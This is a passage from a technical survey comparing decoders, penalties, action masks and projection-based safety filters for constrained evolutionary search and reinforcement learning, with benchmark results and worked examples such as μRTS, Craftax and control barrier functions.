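For the triangle with reference point (0.25, 0.25), the code (0.5, 0.5) could double in length before reaching the corner of the cube, so $t_{\max} = 2$. Moving from the reference point in the same direction reaches the triangle's edge at (0.5, 0.5), so $\tau_{\max} = 0.5$. Then $\tau = 0.25$ and the solution is (0.375, 0.375). This solution lies halfway between the reference point and the triangle's edge, just as the code lies halfway between the cube's centre and its surface.

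Each feasible solution has one code, and nearby codes give nearby solutions, but the decoder stretches the cube unevenly. From the reference point (0.25, 0.25), the edge of the triangle is 0.5 away to the right and 0.25 away to the left. Changing the first coordinate of the central code by 0.1 moves the solution by 0.05 to the right or 0.025 to the left. With a reference point of (0.05, 0.05), the same change moves it by 0.09 to the right or 0.005 to the left. The search then examines the narrow strip on the left very finely and the rest of the triangle coarsely. A random starting population is uneven in the same way. If the feasible region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference point is 0.1, half of all random codes land in the lowest tenth.

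Kozieł and Michalewicz suggest exploiting this by placing the reference point near the expected optimum when the optimum is close to the edge. They tested the idea by running the search once and using the best solution found as the reference point for new runs. On the test problem G10, where the lowest possible value is 7,049, the average result improved from 9,142 to 7,499. On two other problems, the average result became slightly worse.

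When the feasible region is not convex, a line from the reference point may leave it and enter it again. The decoder then joins the feasible stretches end to end. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 4 and only the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 are feasible. The lower half of the code range maps to the first stretch and the upper half to the second. The decoder therefore loses locality, since a code 49 per cent of the way along the range gives 0.98 and one 51 per cent of the way along gives 3.02.

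The guarantee that every code gives a feasible solution also weakens. To find the gaps, the program divides each line into 20 pieces and assumes that each constraint changes from satisfied to violated, or back, at most once within a piece. If a forbidden gap fits inside one piece, both ends of the piece are feasible, so the decoder may return a point in the gap. It can miss a narrow feasible stretch in the same way. Using more pieces makes these errors less likely but takes more time.

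### Results on shared test problems

Kozieł and Michalewicz tested the decoder on eleven problems, G1 to G11, with between 2 and 20 variables. They used a simple algorithm with a population of 70 and ran it 20 times on each problem, for up to 20,000 generations in most cases. The decoder gave good results on ten problems but failed on G5, which has three equality constraints. An equality constraint shrinks the feasible region to a surface with no thickness, so the program has to allow a small tolerance, and this did not work with three such constraints at once. On average, handling the constraints doubled the running time.

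Kozieł and Michalewicz describe their decoder as clearly superior to earlier methods on four of the problems, but figures that Deb quotes from the earlier experiments weaken this claim. On G9, where the minimum is 680.63, a dynamic penalty had reached a median of 680.72 and a worst result of 680.96 with about 350,000 evaluations. The decoder's best result with the same number was 681.43. It did beat the best earlier result on G10, with 7,216 against 7,378.

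Runarsson and Yao then tested a penalty-type method without a penalty weight in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (2000). Their program sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours. If both candidates are feasible, the one with the better objective value moves up. If either is infeasible, the program compares their objective values with a probability of 0.45, and otherwise compares how much they violate the constraints. If lower objective values are better, an infeasible candidate with a value of 6 has a 45 per cent chance of winning a single comparison with a feasible one with a value of 10. The table compares average results on six problems. The decoder had up to 1.4 million evaluations per run on most of them, and stochastic ranking had at most 350,000.

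| Problem | Share of search space that is feasible | Best known value | Decoder, average | Stochastic ranking, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (minimise) | 0.01% | −15 | −14.71 | −15 |
| G2 (maximise) | over 99% | 0.8036 | 0.7967 | 0.7820 |
| G3 (maximise) | close to 0% | 1 | 0.9989 | 1 |
| G4 (minimise) | 52% | −30,665.5 | −30,655.3 | −30,665.5 |
| G6 (minimise) | 0.007% | −6,961.8 | −6,342.6 | −6,875.9 |
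| G8 (maximise) | 0.9% | 0.0958 | 0.0892 | 0.0958 |

Stochastic ranking also did better on G7, G9 and G10 and tied on G11. On G5, where the decoder had failed, it consistently found feasible solutions, with an average objective value of 5,128.8 against a best known value of 5,126.5.

Deb used an even simpler method, in which the program picks two candidates at a time and keeps one as a parent. If only one is feasible, the program keeps that one. If both are feasible, it keeps the one with the better objective value, and if neither is, it keeps the one with the smaller violation. No comparison combines the objective with the violation, so there is no weight to set. On G9, all 50 of Deb's runs ended between 680.634 and 680.651, with about 350,000 evaluations each. On G10, the best result was 7,060, compared with 7,148 for the decoder in its longest runs.

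These comparisons do not isolate the treatment of constraints, because the search algorithms differed too. Using the same three rules on the welded beam, Deb came within 0.1 per cent of the lowest known cost in every run with chromosomes of real numbers and suitable operators, but did not come within 50 per cent in any run with binary chromosomes. Kozieł and Michalewicz also report much better results after changing only how their algorithm chose parents and having it always keep the best candidate. Nearly all runs on G6 then reached the optimum, and all runs on G2 finished near 0.8035, well above the average for stochastic ranking.

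Farmani and Wright (2003), in *Self-Adaptive Fitness Formulation for Constrained Optimization*, came closer to a matched test. They copied the decoder experiment's population size, encoding and method of choosing parents, and replaced the decoder with an adaptive penalty. Their results were better overall. However, their algorithm always kept its best candidate and the original did not, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

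Runarsson and Yao made a better-controlled comparison of two penalty-type methods by running the same algorithm with stochastic ranking and with a dynamic penalty on 13 problems. Stochastic ranking was better on ten, the two tied on one, and the results on the other two were mixed. This is good evidence that the form of a penalty matters, but it doesn't show whether penalties or decoders are better in general.

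The penalty methods sometimes failed to find any feasible solution. Farmani and Wright's algorithm found one in 17 of 20 runs of 5,000 generations on G10 and 9 of 20 on G5. When Runarsson and Yao raised the probability of comparing objectives from 0.45 to 0.475, only 6 of 30 runs on G10 found one. A decoder starts from a feasible reference point, so it always ends with a feasible solution as long as it locates the boundary correctly. But it needs that point first, and Kozieł and Michalewicz found theirs by drawing random points until one was feasible, which takes about 100,000 attempts on average on G10.

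### The case for keeping infeasible candidates

Michalewicz argues that most real applications should not treat infeasible candidates as harmful and eliminate them from the population. He accepts that elimination can work when the feasible region is convex and fills a reasonable share of the search space, but he sees three problems with it otherwise.

A random starting population may contain no feasible candidates. On the G10 benchmark, the chance that a population of 70 includes at least one is about 0.07 per cent. An algorithm that discards infeasible candidates would then almost always have none left, while a penalty based on the amount of violation can guide the population towards the feasible region.

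The search may also have to pass through infeasible candidates to reach the optimum. Suppose the feasible ranges are 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, and mutation moves a candidate by at most 1. A population in the first range can reach the second only through infeasible candidates between 1 and 3. If the algorithm discards these candidates or penalises them very heavily, the population stays in the first range.

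The optimum often lies on the boundary of the feasible region, as it does in ten of the eleven G problems. A population with members on both sides of the boundary can approach it from several directions, whereas a search confined to the feasible region has only one approach if that region is a narrow corridor near the optimum. Michalewicz's survey quotes a 1989 paper by Richardson and colleagues, who wrote that infeasible solutions "should provide information and not just be thrown away".

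The best experimental support comes from Runarsson and Yao, who repeated their tests with the probability set to zero, so that every infeasible candidate ranked below every feasible one. Results worsened on six of the 13 problems and stayed roughly the same on the others. Four of the six have equality constraints, which leave a very thin feasible region. Another, G12, has a feasible region made of 729 separate spheres. The search algorithm did not change, so the ranking of infeasible candidates must account for the difference. However, letting some infeasible candidates rank above feasible ones helped only on certain kinds of problem, and Deb got good results with almost the same strict ordering.

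The argument is strongest against discarding infeasible candidates. A decoder never produces such candidates, so the search cannot learn from them, but the decoder also rearranges the search space. In the example with two stretches, the codes for 0.98 and 3.02 are neighbours, so one small mutation can carry a candidate across the gap. The loss of locality is a drawback of the decoder, but it also lets the search cross forbidden regions.

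Kozieł and Michalewicz tested this ability on G12. With 729 spheres, the decoder coped with the gaps, averaging 0.9991 over ten runs of 500 generations, with a worst result of 0.992 and a possible maximum of 1. Stochastic ranking, which keeps infeasible candidates, did slightly better, reaching the maximum in all 30 of its runs with the same number of evaluations, 35,000. Including the constraints also multiplied the decoder's running time by 103, because each line can cross many spheres.

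A decoder can also help an algorithm search the boundary of the feasible region, because it maps the surface of the cube to that boundary. A solution on the boundary has a code with at least one coordinate at −1 or 1, which an algorithm can reach easily. Kozieł and Michalewicz note that an algorithm could search only the boundary by setting $\tau$ to $\tau_{\max}$. They add that their method evaluates no infeasible solutions, needs no penalty weights and works with any standard evolutionary algorithm.

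Operators that preserve feasibility do not rearrange the search space in this way, but keeping the search inside the feasible region can worsen its results. Michalewicz's survey describes a method that used Genocop's operators to always satisfy the linear constraints and penalised only violations of the nonlinear ones. On one test problem, it did worse than methods that searched the whole space and penalised every kind of violation. This is only one case, but a designer of the method reported it.

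### Where the comparison with policies breaks down

All these experiments measure the quality of the final solution. Infeasible candidates harm nobody, so an algorithm can keep thousands of them for the information they provide. Forbidden actions are equally harmless when a policy learns in a simulator. But a robot that learns on a factory floor gets this information through real collisions, so a method that learns faster by visiting forbidden states may be unacceptable there.

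Engineers can also check an evolved solution before anyone uses it. A solution to G10 is eight numbers, and a program can test them against all six constraints almost instantly. If a run ends without a feasible solution, as 24 of the 30 did in the test above, the engineer knows and can run the search again. Deb argues that there is no point in computing the cost of an infeasible design, because nobody could build it.

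A policy is much harder to check because it can choose a different action in every state. With only ten sensor readings at 100 levels each, there are $10^{20}$ possible states. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so a policy that passes may still choose a forbidden action in an untested state. A mask or safety filter recovers some of the advantage of checking before use by checking each action before it is taken. It also has to finish before the action is due. Taking 100 times as long would only delay an engineer using a decoder, but it could make a moving robot miss its deadline.

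The boundary of the feasible region is also usually clearer in evolutionary search than it is for a learned policy. In the test problems, formulas define it exactly. Coello Coello notes that in many applications the constraints come from a simulator and nobody knows in advance where the boundary lies. Even then, the engineer can check any candidate by running the simulator. Whether a policy's action is safe may depend on what other people or machines do next, so checking it may require predicting their behaviour.

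An exact formula can still be the wrong one, as happened with G4. An earlier paper had misprinted a coefficient in one constraint as 0.00026 instead of 0.0006262. Kozieł and Michalewicz used the misprinted version at first, and their decoder returned a solution with an objective value of −31,021. The constrained quantity had a limit of 92. The misprinted formula gave 91.9995 for this solution, just inside the limit, but the correct one gives about 93.3. Kozieł and Michalewicz noticed the error only because their result was lower than the published minimum of −30,665.5, which led them to compare the formula with its original source. The designer of a policy rarely has a known optimum that would expose such an error.

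## Experiments with discrete actions: masking and penalising

Masks and penalties are easiest to compare when an agent picks each action from a fixed list, as in strategy games and scheduling. The rules usually forbid most of these actions at any given moment, such as walking into a wall or starting a job on a busy machine. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) explained why masking works and compared it with penalties as the number of forbidden actions grew. Later researchers have mostly built on their results.

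### How a mask works

An agent with a mask chooses each action in four steps:

1. The neural network computes a logit for every action on the list.
2. A separate program works out which actions the current state forbids and replaces their logits with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$.
3. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
4. The agent samples an action from these probabilities.

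Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four actions, here called A, B, C and D, each with a logit of 1. Without a mask, each has a probability of 25 per cent. If C is forbidden in the current state, the mask replaces its logit with $-10^8$. A, B and D then have a probability of one third each, and C's is practically zero.

The mask also changes what the agent learns. A policy gradient method adjusts the network to make the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. For a reward of 1, the gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action's logit, and minus the action's probability for every other logit. If the agent chooses A, the gradients are:

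| | A | B | C (forbidden) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, C's gradient is zero because a constant has replaced the logit that the network computed.

The policy gradient theorem still justifies training a network when another program masks its choices. The theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón point out that in any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and the mask therefore count as one policy, and the gradient in the second row is the correct gradient for it. This holds for any mask, including one that forbids actions it should allow.

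### The strategy-game experiment

Huang and Ontañón trained agents in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when a worker harvested a resource and 1 more when the worker brought it back to base. Each command specified a unit's position on the map, a type of action and the details of that action. The agent could usually command only two units, its base and its worker, so a randomly chosen position held one of them 2 times in 16 on the smallest map and 2 times in 576 on the largest.

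Huang and Ontañón compared a mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point for each invalid command, running each version four times for 500,000 steps. The table gives the average return at the end of training. Its last column shows how the masked agents did when the mask was removed after training.

| Map | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
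| 4 × 4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

With the mask, the agents reached 40 on every map. This took 9 per cent of the training on the smallest map and 18 per cent on the largest. With a penalty of 0.01, they also reached 40 on the smallest map, but it took 14 per cent of the training. On the three larger maps, none of the penalties raised the average above 1.

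The largest penalty failed even on the smallest map, although its agents found their first reward about as early as the others. A rough calculation shows that the penalties far outweighed the reward. To harvest by chance, an agent has to pick the worker (1 in 16), the harvest command (1 in 6) and the right direction (1 in 4), which happens about once in 384 tries. In about 336 of those tries, it picks an invalid unit. With a penalty of 1, the agent therefore loses at least 336 points for each point it gains, compared with about 3.4 points with a penalty of 0.01. It can avoid all these losses by picking one of its own units and ordering it to do nothing. The agents with the largest penalty ended up picking no invalid units and earning no reward, which fits this explanation. Huang and Ontañón also conclude that the penalty discouraged exploration.

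*VAM* (2026), a chess study that describes masks to a language model in words, points out that an infinite penalty would in theory work like a mask. In the strategy game, however, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 1 moved the agents' results further from the result with masking.

The agents without a penalty also failed on the larger maps, so penalties cannot be the main cause of the failures there. The agents had too little chance of finding a valid command. As in Pranger and Könighofer's grids, the mask supplied information that the other agents had to discover. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this information speeds up learning, but weaker evidence against penalties themselves.

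Penalties do much better when the list is short. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to assign computing tasks from moving vehicles to between two and five roadside servers. They compared a mask with a fixed penalty, using the same network and training settings for both. The masked agent levelled off at a reward of about 280 after 500,000 steps, and the penalised agent at 240 to 250 after 900,000. The penalised agent's share of infeasible choices peaked near 65 per cent, then fell to about 3 per cent.

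*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) compared agents with and without a mask on a factory scheduling problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. Without the mask, the program replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one, and the agent learned less steadily and ended with a lower reward. The researchers deliberately left out penalties because they measured performance by reward, and subtracting penalties from the reward would have made the masked agent look better than it was.

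### Taking the mask away

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. The agents selected an invalid unit about 64 times per episode on the smallest map and 150 times on the largest. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps.

The example with four actions shows how this can happen. Suppose that training adds the masked gradient to the logits once, so that A rises to 1.67, B and D fall to 0.67, and C stays at 1. Without the mask, the forbidden action C now has a probability of 23 per cent, compared with 16 per cent each for B and D, which are allowed. As Lassoued and colleagues note, masked training can discourage a valid action that turned out badly, but it does practically nothing to discourage an invalid one. The policy therefore gets no direct training against forbidden actions. Their logits still change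 as a side effect of other learning, because the network uses the same parameters in many states.

On the larger maps, the agents whose mask had been removed still earned far higher returns than the penalised agents. But they made far more invalid choices than agents trained with a penalty of 0.1, which selected almost no invalid units on any map. A designer who only wants the task done would prefer the formerly masked agents. If each invalid command caused damage, the agents trained with that penalty would be safer, even though they achieved almost nothing.

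Some methods train with a mask but prepare the policy to work without one. The simplest, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, samples actions from the masked probabilities but updates the network with the unmasked gradient, so choosing A successfully also lowers C's logit. It reached 38.5 on the largest map but took 49 per cent of the training to do so, and the policy changed much more between updates.

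*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the naive gradient is also valid, because it improves the masked and unmasked policies together. The paper also introduces a method that collects experience with the mask but trains the unmasked policy, correcting for the difference between the two policies' probabilities. In the paper's tests, also in μRTS, this method did best even when the agent had to act without the mask. For more complex tasks, the paper recommends a second method, which trains the masked policy while also lowering the probabilities of invalid actions.

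Lassoued and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss for the total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a \text{ invalid}} \pi(a \mid s).$$

With this term, unlike an ordinary penalty, the policy learns to avoid an action without the agent having to take it. But it requires knowing during training which actions are invalid. Their experiments compare only masked and unmasked agents, so they do not show how well the extra term works.

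### How unmasked training suppresses useful actions

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why agents without a mask learn slowly. Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor and then go down a staircase. In the corridor, the command "descend" does nothing, so training lowers its logit there. The network uses many of the same parameters in both places, so the logit also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. When the agent gets there, it may rarely try the command it needs.

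Their theorem covers policies whose logits have the form $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features describing the state and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$. Let $s^*$ be an unvisited state where $a$ is valid, and suppose that two conditions hold. In every visited state, $a$ must be invalid and worse than some valid action. The features of $s^*$ must also overlap with a weighted average of the features of the visited states. Each update then lowers the logit of $a$ at $s^*$ by

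$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $|A_\tau(s,a)|$ measures how much worse $a$ is than the policy's average action. If $n$ actions start out equally likely and $K_T$ is the sum of these reductions over $T$ updates, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the changes to a state's logits add up to zero. Lowering some logits therefore raises others, and the softmax denominator cannot fall below its starting value. For example, suppose there are 43 actions, all corridor states have the same features, and the overlap with the staircase is 0.8. If the logit for "descend" falls by 5 in the corridor, it falls by 4 at the staircase, and the probability there drops from 0.023 to at most 0.0004.

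Zabounidis and colleagues describe this decay as exponential in the number of updates, but the formula supports only the weaker claim that the bound is exponential in $K_T$. Each contribution to $K_T$ contains the action's current probability in the visited states, so the contributions shrink as that probability falls. Suppression at $s^*$ can still be severe, but it should slow down as a result, just as the push against a penalised action does.

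Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions in which the agent collects materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a simpler game with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door when the agent was beside a closed one also fell, from 0.09 to below 0.001.

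Most of the unmasked agents eventually recovered. The largest of the three networks ended training on Craftax with a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In an easier version of the game, it did slightly better without the mask, scoring 19.2 against 18.9. Suppression therefore seems mainly to delay learning, at least in training runs of a billion steps.

Many algorithms try to prevent such a collapse with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. The theorem guarantees that a bonus of weight $\beta$ keeps the probability above $e^{-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Huang and Ontañón used $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the largest reward is 1, the lower bound is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to offer any protection in practice. In the published version of their paper, Zabounidis and colleagues add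 that the bonus gives no direct update in states the agent has not visited.

Invalid actions in Craftax earned no reward and no penalty, so this experiment compares masking with not masking, rather than with penalising. The formula suggests that a penalty would worsen suppression because it increases $|A_\tau(s,a)|$, but the Craftax runs do not test this.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose training with a mask while also teaching the network to predict which actions are valid, so that its predictions can replace the true mask after training. A standard classification loss concentrates on hard predictions, while their version gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour. The table shows the results for the largest network in Craftax.

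| Training | Return with the true mask | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not used | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and standard classifier | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and weighted classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Losing a point of health in Craftax lowers the score by 0.1, so an agent that lost nine points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. With the weighted classifier, the agent did about as well without the true mask as one that had never used a mask. However, a predicted mask, unlike the true one, does not guarantee that every forbidden action is excluded. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the predictions were 99 per cent accurate. If this figure applied to each of the 43 actions and errors were independent, the mask would have at least one wrong entry in about 35 per cent of states.

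### Invalid and dangerous actions

Most of the forbidden actions in these experiments are invalid: they break the rules of the game and merely waste a turn. A dangerous action is one that the agent can carry out but that may cause harm. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies without losing safety, defines the two separately. Under its definitions, each state has a set of actions that the agent can execute, and an executable action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The Craftax mask blocks both kinds: crafting without materials, which does nothing, and stepping into lava, which can kill the agent.

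The rules of a game determine which actions are invalid, so a program can usually compute an exact mask. By contrast, a program often has to predict which actions are dangerous, because the harm may come later, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) stresses. For example, a mask for insulin doses has to rely on forecasts of blood sugar, as a later section describes. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers can often obtain only probabilistic guarantees efficiently when the surroundings change on their own.

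Invalid and dangerous actions also differ in what the agent gains from them. An invalid action gains it nothing, so in theory even a tiny penalty is enough, and the difficulty is finding the valid actions among many others. A dangerous action may be a shortcut to more reward, which takes a larger penalty to deter. The strategy-game experiment does not test this second case, because its agents had nothing to gain from an invalid command.

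The returns and training times in these studies therefore show how fast agents learn, but provide little evidence about harm. The counts of invalid choices come closer to measuring safety, but only if one imagines that each invalid choice was dangerous. The penalised agent of Sayegh and colleagues still made invalid choices 3 per cent of the time, which would then mean about 30 accidents in 1,000 decisions. The masked agent made none throughout training. The penalised agent's rate also comes from training, so its finished policy might do better. Pranger and Könighofer provide more direct evidence from grids with lava, where masks prevented accidents during training.

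Suppression can be useful when the action is dangerous. If "accelerate" has been dangerous in every state an agent has visited, shared parameters will make the agent reluctant to accelerate in similar new states, which is useful if accelerating is dangerous there too. A mask removes the training signal that produces this reluctance. None of the experiments described here tests this for dangerous actions.

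Sayegh and colleagues report a related effect for infeasible actions. They estimated how much each input influenced the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine feasibility, such as each server's free capacity, accounted for 60 per cent of the total influence in the penalised agent and 52 per cent in the masked one. With seven or more servers, which was more than in training, the penalised agent also placed a larger share of the tasks than the masked one. The difference in influence is modest compared with the variation they report, and it does not prove that greater reliance on these inputs caused the better performance.

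### Masks that are incomplete, too strict or unknown

The mask in the strategy-game experiment was incomplete. It covered the choice of unit and of attack target, but the agent could still order a worker to harvest in a direction with no resource. The agents reached 40 anyway, so a mask can greatly speed up learning while leaving many invalid actions available. A safety mask with similar gaps would be much less useful, because a single forbidden action left available might cause an accident.

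A gap in a safety filter can also lead the agent to favour unsafe actions. *RECREG* (2026) describes a filter that learns, while the agent trains, which actions are unsafe. Early on, the filter may let some unsafe actions through. If these earn high rewards, the policy can get stuck proposing them even after the filter has learned to block them. The designer then needs a way to train the policy to stop proposing them.

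A mask that is too strict causes the opposite problem. The agent never tries the actions that the mask wrongly forbids, so it cannot learn from experience that they are good. A mistaken penalty also discourages a good action, but an agent that tries the action occasionally may find that the reward outweighs the penalty. Sometimes a designer can prove that a strict mask does no harm. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) concerns a car factory that stores cars in lanes before painting them. One of the paper's masks forces the agent to take out a car of the current colour whenever one is available, which excludes many valid moves, but a theorem shows that taking out such a car is always optimal.

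Masks can also be updated with new facts without retraining the policy. When a machine breaks down in the scheduling system of Lassoued and colleagues, the program sets the probability of using it to zero and the policy picks the best remaining option. On 19 of 20 small problems with random breakdowns, the agent matched or beat the best of twelve simple scheduling rules. This works because the program registers the failure immediately.

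If nobody knows the mask in advance, the agent has to learn it by making mistakes. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study the cost of doing so when an invalid action ends the episode. They assume that a score decides whether an action is valid, that the score depends linearly on $d$ unknown numbers, and that each attempt reveals the action's exact score. An agent that never repeats a mistake it could have foreseen then makes at most $d$ mistakes, because each one supplies a new equation for the unknown numbers. They also prove that no method can avoid this cost in general. With episodes of $H$ steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, some tasks cost any method an expected total of at least

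$$\frac{H}{4}\min(T,\, d-1)$$

over $T$ episodes. For $d = 21$ and $H = 10$, the loss after 20 episodes is at least 50 points, as much as five perfect episodes.

Reboul and colleagues call penalties a fundamentally flawed way to learn a mask, because they mix an exact fact, whether an action is allowed, with a reward that varies by chance. An agent that records that an action is forbidden can avoid repeating it, whereas a penalty only makes the policy less likely to repeat it. They support this criticism by argument, since their experiments compare two methods of learning a mask with each other, not with penalties.

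The better of their two methods plans when to risk a mistake. It can follow a route it knows is valid and try an uncertain action near the end, when little reward remains to be lost. This makes a mistake less harmful if the only consequence is a shorter episode, but not if the action injures someone. They also tested what happens when the mask changes between tasks, using 1,000 randomly generated examples. Knowing the old mask greatly reduced the losses when the new one was similar. The advantage of careful planning faded as the masks became less similar, because the agent started out certain of fewer actions.

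## Continuous actions: projection onto the allowed set and its effect on learning

A program can mask a list of actions by checking them one by one. A motor speed or steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the program has to describe the allowed values as a set, such as a range, and keep the policy's output inside it. The usual method is projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. However, projection can remove the information the policy needs to learn.

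### From safe states to allowed actions

To enforce a rule about states, such as "stay on the road", a filter has to restrict actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) distinguish between actions that obey the rule now and actions that also allow the system to keep obeying it. The filter has to enforce the second, stricter condition, because a car speeding towards a cliff is still on the road even when it can no longer stop in time.

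One way to do so uses a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose that the state $s$ changes at the rate $f(s) + B(s)a$, where $f(s)$ is the change that happens without any control and $B(s)$ converts the action $a$ into further change. An action is then allowed if

$$\nabla h(s)^\top \big(f(s) + B(s)a\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(s).$$

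The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, since the gradient $\nabla h(s)$ lists how $h$ changes with each part of the state. The constant $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition in this form and requires every state to have at least one available action that meets it.

A robot moves along a line towards a wall 10 metres from its starting point. Its action $a$ is its velocity, from −5 to 5 metres per second. If $p$ is its position and $h = 10 - p$ is the remaining distance, the condition becomes $a \le \alpha(10 - p)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot may move towards the wall at up to 5 metres per second at the start, 1 at the 8-metre mark and 0 at the wall. The remaining distance can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative.

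*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) introduced this type of condition because earlier ones were too strict well inside the safe region. Some required that $h$ never fall, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall at all. The newer condition also moves the robot back towards the safe region after an error. If something pushes the robot to 10.4 metres, the condition requires a speed of −0.2 or lower.

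The choice of $\alpha$ determines how many harmless actions the filter excludes. At 8 metres, moving at 1.5 metres per second for one second would be safe, but $\alpha = 0.5$ forbids it. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 would allow 4 metres per second, but at that speed a controller that updates once per second would drive the robot into the wall. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes continuous updates. If the controller holds each speed for $\Delta t$ seconds, this robot is safe only if $\alpha\,\Delta t \le 1$.

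The condition also needs the action to affect $h$ immediately, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out. If the robot's action is its acceleration, $10 - p$ changes at a rate that depends only on the current speed $v$, so the condition cannot tell good actions from bad ones. For this robot, the designer can subtract the braking distance:

$$h = 10 - p - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

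where $b$ is the strongest possible braking. With $b = 2$, a robot moving at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop, so it must start braking by the 6-metre mark. As long as $h$ is not negative, full braking is always allowed.

Ames and colleagues called the design of such functions an open question for more complex systems with limited motors or brakes. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter may find no solution when the safety condition demands more than the motors can deliver. For linear systems, they give tests that identify in advance a region where a solution always exists.

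Another way to derive the allowed actions uses an invariant set, a set of states that the controller can keep the system in forever. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, use a linear model in which the next state is $As + Ba + Ew$. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $E$ describe the system, and $w$ is an outside disturbance that can take any value in a known set $W$. If $C$ is the invariant set and $U$ contains the actions the equipment can carry out, the allowed actions are

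$$\Omega(s) = \{a \in U : As + Ba + Ew \in C \text{ for every } w \in W\}.$$

Suppose the next state is $s + a + w$, where the action $a$ is at most 0.5 in size and the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.2, and $C$ runs from −1 to 1. At $s = 0.9$, the allowed actions run from −0.5 to −0.1, so doing nothing is forbidden. Every allowed action leads to a state in $C$, where there is always another allowed action, so the system stays safe indefinitely. The proof assumes that the disturbance never exceeds 0.2 in size.

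### The nearest allowed action

Given a policy's raw output $a$, projection solves

$$\bar a = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a' \in \Omega(s),$$

where $\bar a$ is the action that the system executes. If the output is already allowed, projection leaves it alone. For the robot at 8 metres, an output of 5 becomes 1. With a control barrier function and linear limits on the motors, this is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers ran on walking robots and model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

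They applied their method to cruise control and lane keeping in simulation. Their quadratic programme treats a safe distance from the car in front as a hard constraint, which the controller must satisfy, and the desired speed as a soft one, which it can miss for a penalty.

The nearest allowed action is not always the best one. Suppose two motors share a power limit, $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, and the expected cost is $9(a_1 - 2)^2 + (a_2 - 1)^2$. The unrestricted optimum is (2, 1). Projection turns this into (1, 0), which has a cost of 10. The best allowed action is (1.8, −0.8), which has a cost of only 3.6, because an error in the first motor adds nine times as much to the cost as an equal error in the second. Gros and colleagues therefore advise against projecting the best action found by Q-learning, a method that learns the expected cost of each action, and recommend searching the allowed actions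 for the one with the lowest learned cost.

### Action aliasing

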